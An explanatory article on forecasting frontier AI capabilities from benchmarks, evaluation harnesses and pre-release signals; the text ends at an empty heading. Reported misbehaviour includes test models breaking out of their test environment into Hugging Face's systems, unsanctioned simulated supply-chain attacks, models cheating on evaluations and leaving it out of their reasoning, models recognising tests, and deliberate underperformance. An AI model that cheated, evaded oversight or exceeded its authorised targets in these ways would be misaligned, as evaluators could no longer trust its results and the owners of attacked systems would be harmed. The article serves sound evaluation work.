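# Forecasting frontier AI capabilities from public evaluations and pre-release signals

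## What outsiders can see before a new model is released

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Each new model can usually do some things its predecessors could not, and the developer finds out first. Outsiders have to infer these new capabilities from public evidence: the models already on sale, their scores on shared tests, reports from independent testers, and any signs from the company that a release is coming. Forecasting frontier capabilities means using this evidence to make a claim that will later prove true or false, such as "by the end of March some model will do X", and assigning it a probability.

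How much outsiders can see depends on how far along a model is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which went on sale in September 2026, is a convenient example because OpenAI published at least four posts about it in the five weeks before launch.

### One model from training to release

Outsiders cannot see a model's training begin. A developer first adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour, also called weights) using a large body of data, then improves it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. Outsiders learned the scale of Astra's training only on launch day, 3 September, when OpenAI called it the company's largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 of the specialised chips called GPUs, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). They can only guess when training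 started. *GPT 6*, an independent observer's data page, puts the start at around January 2026, without giving a source. The same page dates a pause in reinforcement learning to 14 to 28 August, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own account, because on 18 August the company was already describing a two-week pause in the past tense.

According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on Sunday 2 August that Astra had solved ten long-standing mathematical problems, at a cost of about $2,000 each in tokens, the small pieces of text developers use to measure a model's work. The announcement was a pre-release signal, which is public evidence about a model that nobody outside the developer can use yet. Leaks and anonymous test models are other examples. The announcement showed that a working version of Astra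 existed at least 32 days before the launch.

Companies usually give a new model to their employees before customers, a practice called internal deployment. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes a restricted period of internal use followed by wider availability to staff as a coding agent, but doesn't give dates for them. It was published with the model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives 24 February 2026 as the date when staff could start using an early version, but outsiders could read that date only after the card was published. The period before release matters because a model can already do harm then. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

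The first public warning about Astra itself came on 7 August. Developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have said they will act, and OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking is called Critical. A model reaches it if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only the goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold, and that it had concluded this the night before from evaluations run over the past few days. On this one finding, insiders were about a day ahead of the public. The lead time from this credible warning to Astra's release was 27 days.

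The public learned about the training itself more slowly. OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and disclosed this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when its largest planned run was still on hold. It restarted a large run on 28 August and said so four days later in *Path to Astra* (2026), which also confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. That run was for future versions of Astra, and it began before any customer had used Astra. Anyone who judges the state of the art by the models on sale is therefore looking at models the laboratory has already begun to replace.

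Outside bodies also tested the model before its release, in what are called third-party evaluations. OpenAI's system card includes results from SecureBio (a non-profit that works on biological risks), Irregular (a security company) and the UK AI Security Institute, or AISI (a government organisation). The public could not read these results until launch day, and some results came out later still. On 28 September, 25 days after the launch, AISI published its finding that Astra carries out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations, and does so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

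OpenAI released Astra in stages. It gave the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September. The next day, an OpenAI manager wrote that the rollout had reached ChatGPT Plus subscribers, though Notebookcheck found that they could use Astra only in Work and Codex, and that the ordinary chat window still ran the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Amazon's cloud customers got Astra on 8 September, as AWS announced in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). A forecast that "OpenAI will release its next model by 3 September" would have been true, false or arguable, depending on which of these events the forecaster meant.

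### What the scores on launch day mean

Most of what outsiders know about a new model's abilities comes from benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. ExploitBench, for instance, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The model gets the flawed program and a description of the flaw, and earns credit for each of 16 steps towards full control of the program. A flaw counts as completely solved if any of five attempts reaches full control. The final score is the average over all 41 flaws.

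Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. The benchmark is now saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Astra's score is therefore nearly useless for forecasting, since a successor twice as good would also score 100%.

A second problem with the score is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. On one task, Astra failed to build an attack from the flaw it was given, then broke in using a different published flaw it recalled from memory. OpenAI therefore tested Astra on 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after its training data ended. Astra still took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it also discovered two previously unknown flaws. Memory may therefore have inflated the perfect score, but it does not account for all of the improvement. Outsiders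 could not have known this if OpenAI had run only the public benchmark.

Scores also depend on how the model is tested. The harness is the software around a model in a test, including its tools, prompts, memory and limits on time or tokens. Elicitation is the effort spent on getting the model's best performance. AISI ran several models through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network and let some of them use up to 100 million tokens. The models kept getting further as the token budget grew, so a tester using a tenth of the tokens would have reported weaker performance.

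Differences in testing may explain a disagreement in the evidence on Astra. Irregular gave it 226 hacking challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reported that neither model solved any challenge in the hardest class, and according to OpenAI's card, the firm saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts did see such attacks succeed. They ran Astra at its highest effort in a harness with web access and up to 64 subordinate agents, and it broke a browser after 29 hours. That build turned out to lack some of the browser's usual protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to break the official version. The Critical designation relies more on this internal work than on outside testing. The targets and harnesses both differed, so the two results need not conflict, but a forecaster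 who had only Irregular's numbers could reasonably have guessed that Astra would fall short of the Critical threshold.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluation scores can overstate or understate a model's ability. Developers can train for any task that is precise enough to score automatically, which pushes scores above real ability. An agent can also fail a task it is able to do because it runs into a CAPTCHA or a usage limit. OpenAI treats its own results as a lower bound, since better prompting, longer runs or further training could bring out more ability.

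### Three arrival dates

"When will AI be able to do this?" can refer to when a capability first exists inside a laboratory, when the public can use it, or when anyone can download it. The last concerns open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Qwen3-4B is a small example, and one of OpenAI's tests has Astra retrain such a model for a new purpose. Anyone with the hardware can do the same, and can remove the developer's safeguards in the process. The developer cannot recall a model once others have copied it.

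A forecaster might have predicted in July 2026 that, by the end of September, an AI model would find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turn them into a working attack without human guidance. That would have been right about models inside laboratories, since OpenAI announced this result on 1 September. It would have been wrong about what the public could use. The model, Astra, was on sale by then, but OpenAI had fitted the public version with safeguards. In its normal configuration, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack for a software flaw, OpenAI reported, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, an access programme for approved defenders. Astra could not have made the prediction true of downloadable models, because OpenAI sells access to the model and keeps the weights. When the public can download a model with this capability depends on how long another developer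 takes to publish one as good, a delay known as the open-weight lag.

Anthropic has also explicitly separated the release of a model from the release of some of its abilities. In June 2026, it released one new model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, lacks the relevant safeguards. Abilities that nobody regards as dangerous, such as laying out a spreadsheet, still tend to become available when the model is released, but hacking and biology abilities no longer do.

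Outsiders almost never observe the first date. They learn only the latest it could have been. For example, Astra could solve those mathematical problems by 2 August, but it may have been able to in June. A question about what exists inside a laboratory may therefore stay open for months after the true answer is fixed, or never resolve if the developer has no reason to disclose it.

Which date matters depends on who is asking. A government worried about accidents during training needs the first date, and an employer planning next year's staffing needs the second. The third may matter most to a person defending a hospital network against criminals, though the danger can come sooner if someone steals access or defeats a safeguard.

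### Who makes forecasts, and why they bother

Some of the best-known groups mostly measure capabilities, and others extrapolate from the measurements. METR, a research non-profit, estimates models' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Kapoor and colleagues note that industry leaders and policy analysts widely cite METR's graph of these estimates. AISI, founded in 2023, publishes tests of individual models, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes patterns across more than 30 frontier systems. Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps public data on models and computing power and combines many benchmarks into a capability index that gives each model a single score.

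The Forecasting Research Institute instead collects probabilities from specialists and from forecasters with good track records. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), drew on its work. The AI Futures Project publishes detailed scenarios, the most famous of which is *AI 2027*, and estimates of when major milestones will arrive. Individuals also post predictions, keep tables of expected releases or bet on them, and the quality of their forecasts varies enormously.

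Developers have seen the next model and outside forecasters have not, so for a question about a single release next month, forecasters should probably defer to anything the developer is willing to say. They still have reason to make their own forecasts because the developer chooses what to make public, even when it invites researchers in. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic studying how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Their report appeared on 5 November 2026, and Mother Jones noted that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. The company also decides whether to grant this kind of access at all.

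Developers' knowledge is also limited. Each knows about its own unreleased models but not its rivals'. Even with access to Astra and every tool for testing it, OpenAI took from 7 August to 1 September to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm answer. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often recognise when they are being tested or exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could also miss a dangerous ability.

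The strongest reason to forecast from public trends is that it can give governments more time to act. Twenty-seven days is enough to brief a minister but far too short to pass a law or replace a hospital's software. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. A forecast made a year ahead from public trends will be much vaguer than a developer's warning, but it can be more useful if it arrives while there is still time to act.

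Outsiders can sometimes give others time to prepare. Kapoor and colleagues gave an AI agent the task of building a simple iPhone app and publishing it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention. The project cost about $1,000, of which development accounted for $25. The researchers realized that agents might soon flood app stores with submissions, and told Apple four weeks before they told anyone else.

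## Choosing what to forecast and checking the scores

Two people could watch the same events and give different answers to the question "Will AI be good at hacking by 2027?" "By 2027" can mean before 1 January 2027 or before the end of that year, "AI" can mean a model inside a laboratory or one on sale, and "good" has no agreed meaning. Forecasters usually deal with this by tying the question to a benchmark score. They then have to specify anything else that could change the same model's score.

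### Writing a question that can be settled

ExploitBench would be a poor choice for the hacking question because Astra has already scored 100% on it. Scores on ExploitGym, another hacking benchmark, can still rise. The software developer Simon Willison lists OpenAI's own results as 42.4% for Astra and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a gap of 12.1 points. If the next model improves on Astra by the same amount, it will reach 54.5%, so a threshold of 55% leaves the answer in doubt.

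Different versions of a benchmark can share a name. Sol scored 78.5% on the public ExploitBench, but OpenAI also has an internal version, for which it published a score of 5.5% and changed it to 11.5% later the same day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found the change by comparing archived copies of the launch post. A question about "Sol's ExploitBench score" would therefore have had three possible answers within a few hours. The question has to specify the version, which publication counts, and on what day.

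The question must also specify who reports the score. Developers publish first but choose the test conditions, while independent testers publish later and follow their own rules. ARC Prize, a non-profit that maintains a series of puzzle benchmarks called ARC-AGI, runs its own tests on hidden tasks and allows itself up to 30 days after a model's release to publish the results. A model released in late December might have no verified score until late January, so a question that closes at the end of the year must specify whether the release or the publication has to fall before the deadline. Even a written policy can be open to dispute. ARC Prize's policy caps the cost of any single run at $10,000, yet ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists twelve runs, the cheapest of which cost $17,332.

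Finally, the maintainers may change or withdraw the test before the deadline. Voiding the question in that case wastes the forecast, but answering "no" rewards pessimists for an accident. One reasonable compromise is to let any qualifying score published before the withdrawal stand, and otherwise to void the question. The vague question might then become:

> Will a developer or an independent tester publish a score of 55% or more on ExploitGym for any AI model, released or not, before 00:00 UTC on 1 January 2027? The tasks and scoring must be the same as for OpenAI's 42.4% result with GPT-6 Astra. Any harness is allowed if the publisher describes it and nobody helps the model during a run. Runs in which the model broke the rules count as failures. A score doesn't count if the publisher lowers it below 55% within 30 days of publication. The question is void if the maintainers withdraw or change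 the test before a qualifying score appears.

This question is much narrower than the original. A "yes" would show progress on one set of hacking tasks, but not whether criminals could get past the model's safeguards. A forecaster who cares about that should write a second question about the safeguards and keep the two probabilities separate.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. The score depends partly on how many actions the model needs compared with human testers.

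ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses and published both sets of results on launch day. Its Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it coherently.

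| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored far higher in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning turned off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper, at roughly $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard runs. Oddly, Astra scored 35.2% in the Standard harness with no reasoning but 17.5% with a little. ARC Prize uses single runs rather than averages, so we can't tell from its table whether this difference is chance or a real effect.

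OpenAI had explained the mechanism five weeks before the launch in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reported that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out each game afresh at every move, with a shrinking record of what it had tried. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI sells these features and so had an interest in the result, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support it.

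ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a fair comparison between developers, and thinks a truly general intelligence should manage with it. OpenAI prefers settings that match how people use its products. Both positions are reasonable, and a question about what customers can do should probably use OpenAI's settings. A trend should use the same harness at both ends. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% spread alongside Sol's 7.8%, a Standard-harness score, and admits that The Next Web had printed the comparison too. That comparison implies a gain of 92 points, but the gain on the Standard harness, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is 55 points. A forecaster who extrapolated from the larger number would credit the new model with 37 points that came from the harness.

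Some harnesses also contain human knowledge of particular tasks. The Decoder reported that in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Retained reasoning is different, since it helped Astra on hidden games. The Next Web also mentions an Nvidia harness that raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.2% and enabled it to clear every level. If that harness contains no knowledge of the games, an older model could already achieve part of Astra's apparent gain.

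### When the test itself is wrong

FrontierMath contains several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, and its hardest part, Tier 4, is at research level. In a notice dated 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 42% of the problems had errors and that 338 problems remain. The site systems-analysis.ru lists 135 problems as corrected and 12 as removed, of the original 350, which agrees with Epoch's percentage.

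Errors of this kind cap the score. If a third of the reference answers are wrong, a flawless mathematician scores about 67%, and a trend line that flattens near that level looks like stalled progress. Correcting the answers then raises scores even though the models haven't improved. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* relays Epoch's finding that all scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. The old version was therefore still usable for comparing models, but it was unreliable for measuring how much of the benchmark the best model had left to solve. Epoch has rescored a selection of older models on the new version, and a trend should use only scores from that version.

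SWE-bench Verified may have misled forecasters in the same way. In each of its 500 tasks, drawn from real software projects, a model must change the code so that a set of automatic tests passes. Useful Machines summarises OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve. The auditors found material faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark). If no correct solution could pass those tasks, the highest legitimate score would be 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, and faults in the test may largely explain this apparent slowdown. This is a rough calculation, because models can pass some faulty tasks, and the 362 tasks outside the audit may also have faults.

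The tasks had also leaked into training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) called the benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommended replacing it with SWE-bench Pro. That recommendation did not last, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are also broken. According to NeuronFeed, AI agents inspected the tasks and ran the tests, then five software engineers independently reviewed each flagged task. The engineers judged that 9.4% of tasks had tests that checked too little, more than twice the share the agents had found.

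Tests that are too lenient raise scores by accepting wrong solutions, while tests that are too strict lower them. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the roughly 30% of tasks that are broken were all impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%, so models must have passed some of them. Lenient tests explain part of this. Copying may explain more of it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after catching models taking solutions from the projects' own histories.

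### Checking a score before it enters a trend

Even on a sound test, weak elicitation produces scores below a model's real ability, so forecasts based on them come out too low. The usual sign is a score that is still rising at the largest budget tried. Astra's Standard-harness score was still rising between the two highest effort levels, so 62.7% may not be its maximum even with that harness. Testers can plot the score against the budget and treat the last point as a lower bound if the curve hasn't levelled off. They should also rerun older models under the new settings so that gains from better testing aren't mistaken for faster progress.

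Cost limits how much testers can do. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude agents wrote a C compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost at about $20,000. Testers cannot spend that much on each task in a benchmark with hundreds of tasks.

#### Contamination

Contamination, by contrast, makes forecasts too high. The simplest check compares public tasks with hidden or newly written ones, as OpenAI did when it tested Astra on recently disclosed browser flaws. For outside submissions, ARC Prize accepts a new score only if the public and hidden results are within 10 percentage points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The tolerances differ because the two sets are not always equally hard. On ARC-AGI-3 the public games are harder, so a model should do better on the hidden ones. Sol instead scored 13.3%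 on the public games and had a headline score of 7.8%, which presumably comes from the hidden set, as ARC Prize's leaderboard scores do. The difference is small and may be chance, but leaked games would produce the same pattern.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tried a method that does not depend on hidden tasks. They collected results for about 5,000 models and tested 2,000 more, across six benchmarks, to estimate how high a score a given amount of computing can buy. For each benchmark they fitted an S-shaped curve:

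q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + bz))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of the number of arithmetic operations used in a model's initial training, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The curve shows the score that 98% of models trained with that much computing should not exceed. At 10²⁴ operations, that score is 54% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark.

The researchers then fitted the curve to one period's models and checked it against the next period's. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models under the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On the hard mathematics problems, newer models kept scoring above it. A leaked exam should also push models above the curve, but the team found no clear evidence of inflated scores when it checked frontier models on AIME-2025, an American mathematics competition for school students.

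That is mildly reassuring, but the method is weakest for mathematics. Better training keeps raising the curve there, so a score above it could reflect either a leak or real progress, and a small leak could easily go unnoticed. Outsiders also have to estimate how much computing power went into most closed models.

#### Cheating

A model can also complete a task by breaking its rules, which makes the score too high if nobody notices. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as an out-of-scope or explicitly forbidden action that achieves the goal by an unintended shortcut. The definition does not require intent to deceive. In AISI's hacking tests, a model searches a simulated system for a hidden string of characters, within stated limits. AISI used another AI model to read the full record of each run and flag violations, and checked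 this monitor against examples that people had found.

All five models cheated in some of their runs. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates, based on 475 runs per model:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

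If the runs were independent, each rate has a margin of error of roughly 3 points, so the order of the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. AISI saw no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated. It treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases.

These are attempts, many of which failed. AISI reviews its transcripts by hand and believes no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. If every detected attempt had succeeded and counted as a pass, a less careful tester's scores could have been up to 8 to 14 points too high. Asking the models would not have solved the problem, because their answers described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

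Testers also have to decide how to score runs in which they catch the model cheating. Suppose a model passes 50 of 100 runs but cheated in 10 of those 50. Its raw score is 50%, which falls to 40% if the cheated runs count as failures and to about 44% if they are left out. Counting them as failures may be too harsh, because the model might have succeeded without cheating. The choice can matter a great deal. Cheating disrupted METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol so badly that METR ended up with three time horizons for the model.

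Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok on CheatBench, a benchmark by the non-profit Center for AI Safety. A researcher at the center said that plain instructions such as "Do your own work" can reduce cheating. A forecaster should therefore check whether the tester stated the rules, read the transcripts and published the score with and without the suspect runs.

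#### Models that recognise a test

A model that knows it is being tested may behave differently than it would in use. For dangerous abilities, the main worry is deliberate underperformance, which would make forecasts too low. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's trends report, reports that models can sometimes do this when prompted, but that there was not yet evidence of them trying it spontaneously. This bias is probably small on an ordinary coding benchmark, where a model has been trained to score as well as it can.

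Tests of good behaviour have the reverse problem, since a model may look safer than it is if it recognises the test. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Yet the British institute later found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulation more often than its predecessors. Readers cannot tell from the scores alone whether Astra recognised OpenAI's test or the two sets of tasks simply differed.

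Evaluators can search a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, but finding none proves little if models also leave cheating out of their reasoning. A better check is to compare test results with behaviour on realistic work that the model has no reason to think is a test. This is expensive, so forecasters will usually have to widen their ranges instead.

#### Selective reporting

Developers decide which results to publish, and they usually choose ones that make their models look better than they would under average conditions. OpenAI wrote in its launch post for Astra that the scores were "the maximum at any effort". Taking the maximum of several noisy scores inflates the result. If six effort levels were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the six would exceed the true score by about 2.5 points on average. Forlini reported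 that a draft sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3 and the live post gave 99.99%. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI had probably just switched to the better run.

Other numbers moved back and forth. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points and that its edits gave the best estimate of available performance. Two of the changes did favour Anthropic. But Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that OpenAI's system card omitted the number of questions in the hallucination test, so outsiders could not judge how much noise to expect.

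A constant overshoot raises the whole trend without changing its slope, but the trend becomes too steep if developers try more settings with each new model. The most useful correction is a score from someone other than the developer. The Next Web reported that Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index, the same as the model it replaced. Forecasters should also save a dated copy of any page they rely on and check who paid for the test. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, and that this funding became public only when OpenAI announced that o3 had scored just over 25% on the test. Other models had scored under 2%.

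### When a test can no longer show a limit

Failures on a benchmark help establish what a model cannot do. If a model solves the easy tasks and fails the hard ones despite good elicitation, its ability probably lies somewhere in between. Once it solves every task, the benchmark gives only a lower bound on its ability, and a developer can no longer point to low scores as a reason to think the model is safe.

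A benchmark can become outdated quickly. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%. ARC Prize expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after learning to solve the games. But in September, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels in the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize plans new versions roughly once a year, but this one lasted about six months.

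New tests can restore some of the lost evidence. The Remote Labor Index, also from the Center for AI Safety, gives agents jobs from freelance websites. A year ago the best agent completed 2.5% of them, and IT Brew reports that the leading models now produce passable work about a fifth of the time. They still fail on most of the jobs, so the index still provides some evidence of what they can't reliably do. That may not last, because the success rate has risen eightfold in a year.

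Another option is the open-ended trial. Kapoor and colleagues argue for giving agents a few long tasks in real settings and having experts study the records closely. These trials can reveal weaknesses that a saturated benchmark misses. Their survey found that agents were still unreliable at operating software by sight, and could handle only much shorter tasks that way than in text. However, results are hard to reproduce, and help from people can make it hard to tell what the agent did by itself.

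The trials are also better at showing what a model can do than what it can't. One success proves that a task is possible, but a model that succeeds 20% of the time will fail five attempts in a row about a third of the time. To rule out a 20% success rate with 95% confidence, a tester would need 14 straight failures. At the cost of the C compiler experiment, 14 attempts would cost about $280,000 for one task, and the result would apply only to the harness the tester used.

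## Forecasting a benchmark score from many earlier ones

Forecasters can predict a model's score on a new benchmark by pooling results from many older ones. This helps because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. Extending the trend in a single benchmark's past scores rarely works for long, because most recent benchmarks saturate within a year or two. A benchmark has too few scores to show a trend at first, and later leaves no room for improvement.

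### Why scores move together

Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation between each pair of 17 benchmarks. A rank correlation is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so sharing a category makes only a small difference.

Part of this agreement reflects the passage of time. Epoch AI warns that correlations come out higher when a benchmark has few scores spread over many years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. A 2026 model beats a 2023 model at both coding and geography, even if the two skills are unrelated among models of the same age. This matters a lot to someone choosing between two new models, but less to a forecaster, who mostly wants to know how much scores will change with another year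 of progress.

The rest is probably because developers improve models by spending more on computing, which raises scores on almost every benchmark. Zhang and colleagues reduced their six benchmarks to a few underlying dimensions and found that three dimensions explained about 95% of the variation between models. Only the dimension that explained the most variation rose clearly with the computing used in training.

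Researchers disagree about how many separate abilities the scores reflect. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Burnell and colleagues (2023), who found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), with Ilic (2023), who found one. It attributes such conflicts partly to sets of tests that are not diverse enough. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one dimension dominates its data on 39 benchmarks. The next dimension is a tendency to be strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics, as Claude models often are. One number per model is therefore a good approximation for most questions, but a poor one for questions about a specialised skill.

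### One number per model

Exam boards have a similar problem when they compare students who sat different exams. They use item response theory, which estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to whole benchmarks, and Epoch AI uses a version of this adaptation for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

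Suppose a model has capability C and a benchmark has difficulty D, measured on the same scale. The expected score p should depend on the difference C − D, but it can't rise in a straight line for ever because it has to stay between 0 and 1. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), have no upper limit, and their logarithm has no lower limit either. The simplest assumption is therefore that the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line:

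ln(p / (1 − p)) = a(C − D)

Solving for p gives the formula behind the index:

p = σ(a(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(C − D))

The symbol σ stands for this S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope, a, controls how quickly the score changes around that point. For a model with score p, one extra point of capability raises the score by about a × p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%, where it equals a/4.

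Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two real benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but very different slopes:

| | WeirdML (a = 0.08) | ARC-AGI (a = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at C = 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at C = 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at C = 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The S-curve is partly a matter of convenience, because a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fitted Ho and colleagues' data equally well.

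#### Estimating capability from an incomplete table

Nobody has run every model on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing. The method still works because different benchmarks have been run on some of the same models.

Suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 50% on the easier test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. A newer model scores 73% on the same test. Its log-odds are 1, which at this slope puts it 10 points above the old model. The newer model scores 50% on the harder test, so that test is 10 points more difficult. If the newest model scores 73% on the harder test, it is 20 points above the old model, even though no test has scores for both.

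Real scores are noisy, and the slopes are unknown too. The researchers therefore estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimising the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. They left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The researchers fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI's index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A value of 150 therefore means nothing by itself, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* points out, but differences between models are meaningful. When the index was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

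Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability instead of a single best fit. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. To make the calculation possible, Epoch AI treats a score of 100% as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this choice. This could happen because, under the formula, a score of 99.9% on a test with a slope of 0.15 implies a capability 15 points higher than a score of 99% does. A model's other scores will reduce the effect, but it could grow as more benchmarks saturate.

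The choice of benchmarks seems to have only a modest effect on the estimated trend. Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, and the estimated yearly improvement of the best models mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 on their scale, with a median of 0.54. They also found that models looked 0.12 units more capable on tests whose results developers advertise than on tests developers ignore. That gap equals two to three months of progress and could be due to chance. However, the set of benchmarks leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so an index built mainly from office tasks might show a different trend.

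### A worked forecast

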